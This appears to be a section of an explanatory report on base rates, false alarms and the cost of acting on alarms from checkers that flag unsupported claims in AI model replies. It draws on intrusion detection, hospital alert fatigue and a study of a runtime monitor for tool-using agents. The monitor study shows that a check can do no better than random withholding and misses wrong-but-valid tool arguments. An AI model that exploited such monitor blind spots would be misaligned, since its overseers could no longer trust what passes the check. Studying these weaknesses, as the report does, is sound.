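An alarm multiplies the odds that a claim is faulty by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is about 6 for this checker. If 2% of claims are faulty, an alarm raises the odds from 1 to 49 to about 6 to 49. An alarm is more likely right than wrong only if more than 14% of claims are faulty.

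*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is 99% accurate, used for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the ill.

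Reducing false alarms would also help the claim checker more than improving detection. At a base rate of 2%, perfect detection would raise its precision from 11% to 16%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise precision to 20% with no improvement in detection. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 11% to about 1.4%.

### Which inputs are measured

The measured rates of 67% and 11% are averages over eleven datasets. On one set of meeting summaries, Reader A caught 65% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 3% of supported ones, which would give a precision of 33% at a base rate of 2%. On ExpertQA, the rates were 51% and 30%, which would give a precision of 3% at the same base rate.

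The base rates of 2% and 10% are assumptions. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests language models as checkers of medical physics calculations, uses the same formula and also calls its base rate hypothetical. Half the items in its test contain a planted error, usually a large one, and the paper states its assumption that the checkers' error rates will stay the same when errors are rarer. If the faults in ordinary traffic are subtler than those in a test, the detection rate and precision will both be lower.

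Vectara's leaderboard shows how often models add unsupported content when summarising a set of articles. Vectara's detection model scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. According to Hobbs and Hinson, who give the leaderboard's figures for 22 October 2026, between 6.5% and 19.2% of summaries by the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models counted as hallucinations. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than any of these, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

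These rates are per summary. If each summary contains ten claims and faults are independent, a rate of 6.5% to 19.2% per summary corresponds to 0.7% to 2.1% per claim, and Reader A's precision would be 4% to 12%. If a bad summary usually contains several faults, the rate per claim is higher.

The detection model's own false alarms also affect the leaderboard. Suppose it catches 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. A model that writes bad summaries 2% of the time would then have a measured rate of 6.5%, mostly because of false alarms. An assistant that answers questions from a short policy may make fewer errors than a model that summarises long articles, but it may make more if customers ask about matters the policy doesn't cover.

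The travel company therefore has to measure its own base rate by having people label a random sample of claims, including ones that raised no alarm. This takes a lot of labelling. If 20 claims in a sample of 1,000 are faulty, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. Precision is easier to measure because staff only have to label the alarms, but they learn nothing from those labels about the faults the checker missed.

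### Longer answers raise more false alarms

The checker can raise a false alarm on any claim in a reply. If its errors are independent and it wrongly flags a sound claim with probability f, the probability that it raises at least one alarm on a sound reply of n claims is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Claims in a sound reply | 11% false-alarm rate per claim | 1% false-alarm rate per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% |
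| 3 | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 44% | 5% |
| 10 | 69% | 10% |
| 20 | 90% | 18% |

To limit false alarms to 5% of sound ten-claim replies, the checker could wrongly flag only about one sound claim in 200. In practice, a checker's errors tend to cluster in the same replies, so the share of such replies with a false alarm is probably lower than 69%.

At a base rate of 2% per claim, the company's blocking every ten-claim reply that raised an alarm would stop 73% of all ten-claim replies, and 78% of the blocked replies would be completely sound. Rewriting only the flagged sentence does much less damage.

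### When an alarm is worth acting on

Whether to act on a suspected fault depends on how likely it is and on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a reply is faulty. C_false is the cost of acting on a sound reply. C_miss is what the company loses by not acting on a faulty one, after subtracting what the action would have cost. As with replacing a stored fact, the expected costs are (1 − p)·C_false for acting and p·C_miss for not acting, so acting is better when

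p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This rule is a simple case of what statisticians call the reject option, which Do Rosario and Atef trace to Chow's 1970 work.

Suppose each reply contains one claim, and a faulty reply costs the travel company $50 on average. If the assistant blocks a reply, the customer phones the office, which costs $8 whether or not the reply was faulty. Having staff review a reply before it goes out costs $2. A log entry costs five cents in reading time at the end of the week. Logging doesn't help the customer who received the reply, but an entry about a real fault is worth $5 because staff can correct the cause.

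| Action | C_false | C_miss | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | $8 | $50 − $8 = $42 | 16% |
| Send it to a person first | $2 | $50 − $2 = $48 | 4% |
| Log it | $0.05 | $5 − $0.05 = $4.95 | 1% |

If the checker gives only a yes-or-no verdict, p for a flagged reply is the precision. At a base rate of 2%, precision is 11%, which is high enough to justify logging or reviewing a flagged reply but not blocking it. Without a check, faults in 1,000 replies cost $1,000. Blocking every flagged reply raises the total to about $1,300, because the company pays for 121 phone calls to stop 13 faults. Reviewing every flagged reply lowers it to about $570. At a base rate of 10%, precision is 40% and blocking also saves money.

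Review always costs less than blocking in this example because the reviewers are assumed to find every fault. If they miss one flagged fault in five, a review costs $2 plus an expected $10·p for missed faults. The cheapest policy is then to send replies when p is below 5%, review them between 5% and 60%, and block them above 60%. The company might also have to block replies at night, when nobody can review them.

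The threshold can be much lower when a fault is expensive. Hobbs and Hinson mention a California appeals court that sanctioned an attorney $5,000 for citing a case that does not exist. If looking up a citation costs $10 and reliably prevents such a sanction, the lookup is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fabricated citation exceeds 0.2%.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that claims given a 30% probability of being faulty are faulty about 30% of the time. The decision model Jev was not calibrated in Do Rosario and Atef's test. Of the claims given about a 5% probability of being supported, 29% were supported, so the stated 95% probability of a fault should have been 71%.

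A score calibrated on a benchmark also needs adjusting for the share of claims that are unsupported in actual use. In that test, 40% of the claims were unsupported. If only 2% are unsupported in use, a claim with a benchmark score of 50% has about a 3% probability of being unsupported, and one with a score of 90% has about a 22% probability. The adjustment assumes that supported and unsupported claims otherwise resemble those in the benchmark.

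The threshold that maximises Youden's J may also not be the one that minimises cost, because J gives the detection rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight. When 2% of claims are faulty, equal weights minimise cost only if a missed fault costs 49 times as much as a false alarm. In the example, a miss costs 24 times as much as a false alarm that leads to a review and about 5 times as much as one that leads to a block, so the company should use a threshold that flags fewer claims than the one that maximises J.

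### Random withholding as a baseline

Any check that withholds answers will reduce the number of wrong ones that reach users, even if it chooses at random. If a share w of answers is wrong and the check withholds a random share a, the share that are both delivered and wrong falls to w·(1 − a), which is zero if the check withholds everything.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, compared a runtime monitor with this baseline. The agents used simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. The monitor withheld an answer after the second failed tool call, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It also logged expressions of uncertainty but did not act on them.

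On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding answers at random at the same rate would have lowered that share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from picking out wrong answers better than chance.

The rule about failed tool calls withheld 139 answers, and 85% of those alarms were right. The other rule, about numbers, withheld 62, and only 24% were right, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. Random alarms would have been right 56% of the time.

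Precision therefore has to be compared with the base rate. The number rule's precision of 24% is about twice the 11% calculated for the claim checker, but it is less than half the rule's base rate, while the claim checker's precision is more than five times its own. Switching off the number rule would therefore have improved the monitor.

Gurram also tested three small open-weight models on 300 tasks each.

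| Model | Answers withheld | Wrong without the monitor | Wrong with the monitor | Wrong with random withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5% | 55.8% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 37.3% |

The monitor reduced wrong answers on every model, but on the three open-weight models it did no better than chance. With Qwen2.5-7B, the answers it let through were right 29.9% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the model without a monitor.

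Even the small gain on GPT-4o-mini is doubtful. The scores in the table come from a crude program that looked for words shared between the answer and the task description. Gurram rescored the runs with a stricter program that checks which tools the agent called, with what settings, and whether the values in the answer came from those tools. On the 475 tasks this program could score, the monitor had withheld 186 answers. The run without the monitor had answered 100 of those 186 tasks wrongly, whereas withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. Some of the shortfall may come from comparing separate runs, since two identical runs of this model disagreed on about 15% of the labels. Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor reduces hallucination on every model that calls tools.

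The monitor also could not detect a serious kind of error. When Gurram changed one argument of a tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as another city, the rule about failed calls fired on 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of unaltered runs of the same tasks. The altered call ran normally, so there was no failure to detect.

Comparing a check with random withholding takes little extra work. The travel company can run a new check in logging mode, label a random sample of all replies, and see whether the flagged ones are faulty more often than the rest. Because both rates come from the same set of replies, differences between runs don't affect the result. For the ten-claim replies described earlier, the check would stop 89% of the faulty ones, but blocking 73% of replies at random would already stop 73% of them.

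### What the remedies cost

The simplest ways to reduce false alarms are to require a second checker to agree and to check fewer claims. The table gives the results for 1,000 claims at a base rate of 2%, using Reader A's error rates for every check. The second row assumes that the two checkers' errors are independent. The third assumes that a fifth of the claims are consequential and that these are no more likely to be faulty than the rest.

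| Method | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed faults | Precision | Checks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker, every claim | 13 | 108 | 7 | 11% | 1,000 |
| A second checker must agree | 9 | 12 | 11 | 43% | 1,121 |
| One checker, consequential claims only | 3 | 22 | 17 | 11% | 200 |

Requiring two checkers to agree is less effective than it looks here, because real checkers share errors. In the test by Do Rosario and Atef, Jev wrongly flagged 54 of 297 supported claims. The published counts imply that 42 of those false alarms would have remained if Jev's alarms had counted only when GPT-6 Astra agreed. Independent errors would have left about 14. The rule would have lost only 4 of Jev's 152 correct alarms, so it would have done little harm and little good with this pair. It would also have raised the cost from about 5 cents per 1,000 claims to nearly $4, because Astra would have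 had to read everything Jev flagged. Claims that need the second check also take longer, because the models run one after the other.

A variant from intrusion detection needs only one detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies of waiting before responding instead of acting on every signal. The travel company could log single alarms and investigate once several replies have contradicted the same entry, though this would be too late for the customers who received those replies.

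In escalation, a system accepts a cheap checker's verdict when that checker's confidence is high and sends the other claims to a better checker. Do Rosario and Atef simulated this with Jev and Astra.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3 | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Jev, with uncertain claims sent to Astra | 74.1 | 19.2% | $2.92 |
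| Astra alone | 73.8 | 14.1% | $8.93 |

Escalation cost a third as much as using Astra for everything, but it passed about 51 more of every 1,000 unsupported claims. That difference narrowly misses statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests in the paper. Escalation cost 61 times as much as Jev alone, and its gain in balanced accuracy over Jev could be due to chance.

Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random cost $2.81 and was about as accurate as selecting them by Jev's confidence. Jev's confidence helped little because it separates Jev's right verdicts from its wrong ones only moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72. Jev reported a probability of exactly 0 or 1 for ten of its wrong verdicts, so no confidence threshold would have escalated them.

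Sending less confident verdicts to people for review can make the accepted verdicts much safer, but it takes a lot of the reviewers' time. When the researchers kept only the 35% of verdicts in which Jev was most confident, Jev passed just 2.1% of the unsupported claims in that group. People would still have to judge the other 65% of claims, and customers would have to wait for the result.

Checking only consequential claims, such as those about money or safety, is the least resource-intensive remedy for false alarms. It reduces their number but doesn't raise precision unless those claims are also more likely than others to be faulty.

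In the table, 16 of the 17 missed faults are in claims that the checker never reads. Missing them is acceptable if they do little harm. The closest field evidence comes from hospitals. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose software raised an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant on later review. The centre withdrew the system and brought it back with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept the remaining ones. The account doesn't include how many useful alerts were also removed.

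### How people respond to frequent alarms

A review prevents harm only if the reviewer still pays attention. Clinical software provides the best evidence on this, because hospitals record how doctors and nurses respond to each alert.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

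Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If the relationship held at every level, a clinician who accepted 27% of reminders at two per visit would accept about 13% at four. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although this result is based on only six reminders. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and a review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Their own study is observational, so clinicians with many reminders may have differed in other ways from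 those with few.

Even careful reviewers can have a high override rate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that staff may override an alert because it is a duplicate, because they know of an exception, or because they have made a justified decision. If only 11% of alarms are correct, a perfect reviewer dismisses the other 89%. The danger is that reviewers also dismiss correct alarms. In some of the hospital studies covered by *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, staff ignored alarms that could have indicated a patient's decline, or switched alarms off.

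Reviewers of chatbot replies may behave differently from clinicians, but the travel company can test its own staff by adding a few known faults to the review queue and counting how many they catch. The catch rate changes the threshold for review. With a $2 review and a $50 fault, a review is worthwhile when p exceeds 4.4% if reviewers catch 90% of flagged faults. If false alarms have made them so inattentive that they catch only 10%, p has to exceed 40%, and alarms with a precision of 11% are no longer worth reviewing. Fixing the cause of a repeated false alarm, such as an ambiguous entry in the record, therefore saves more than the cost of the individual reviews, because it also helps staff catch real faults.
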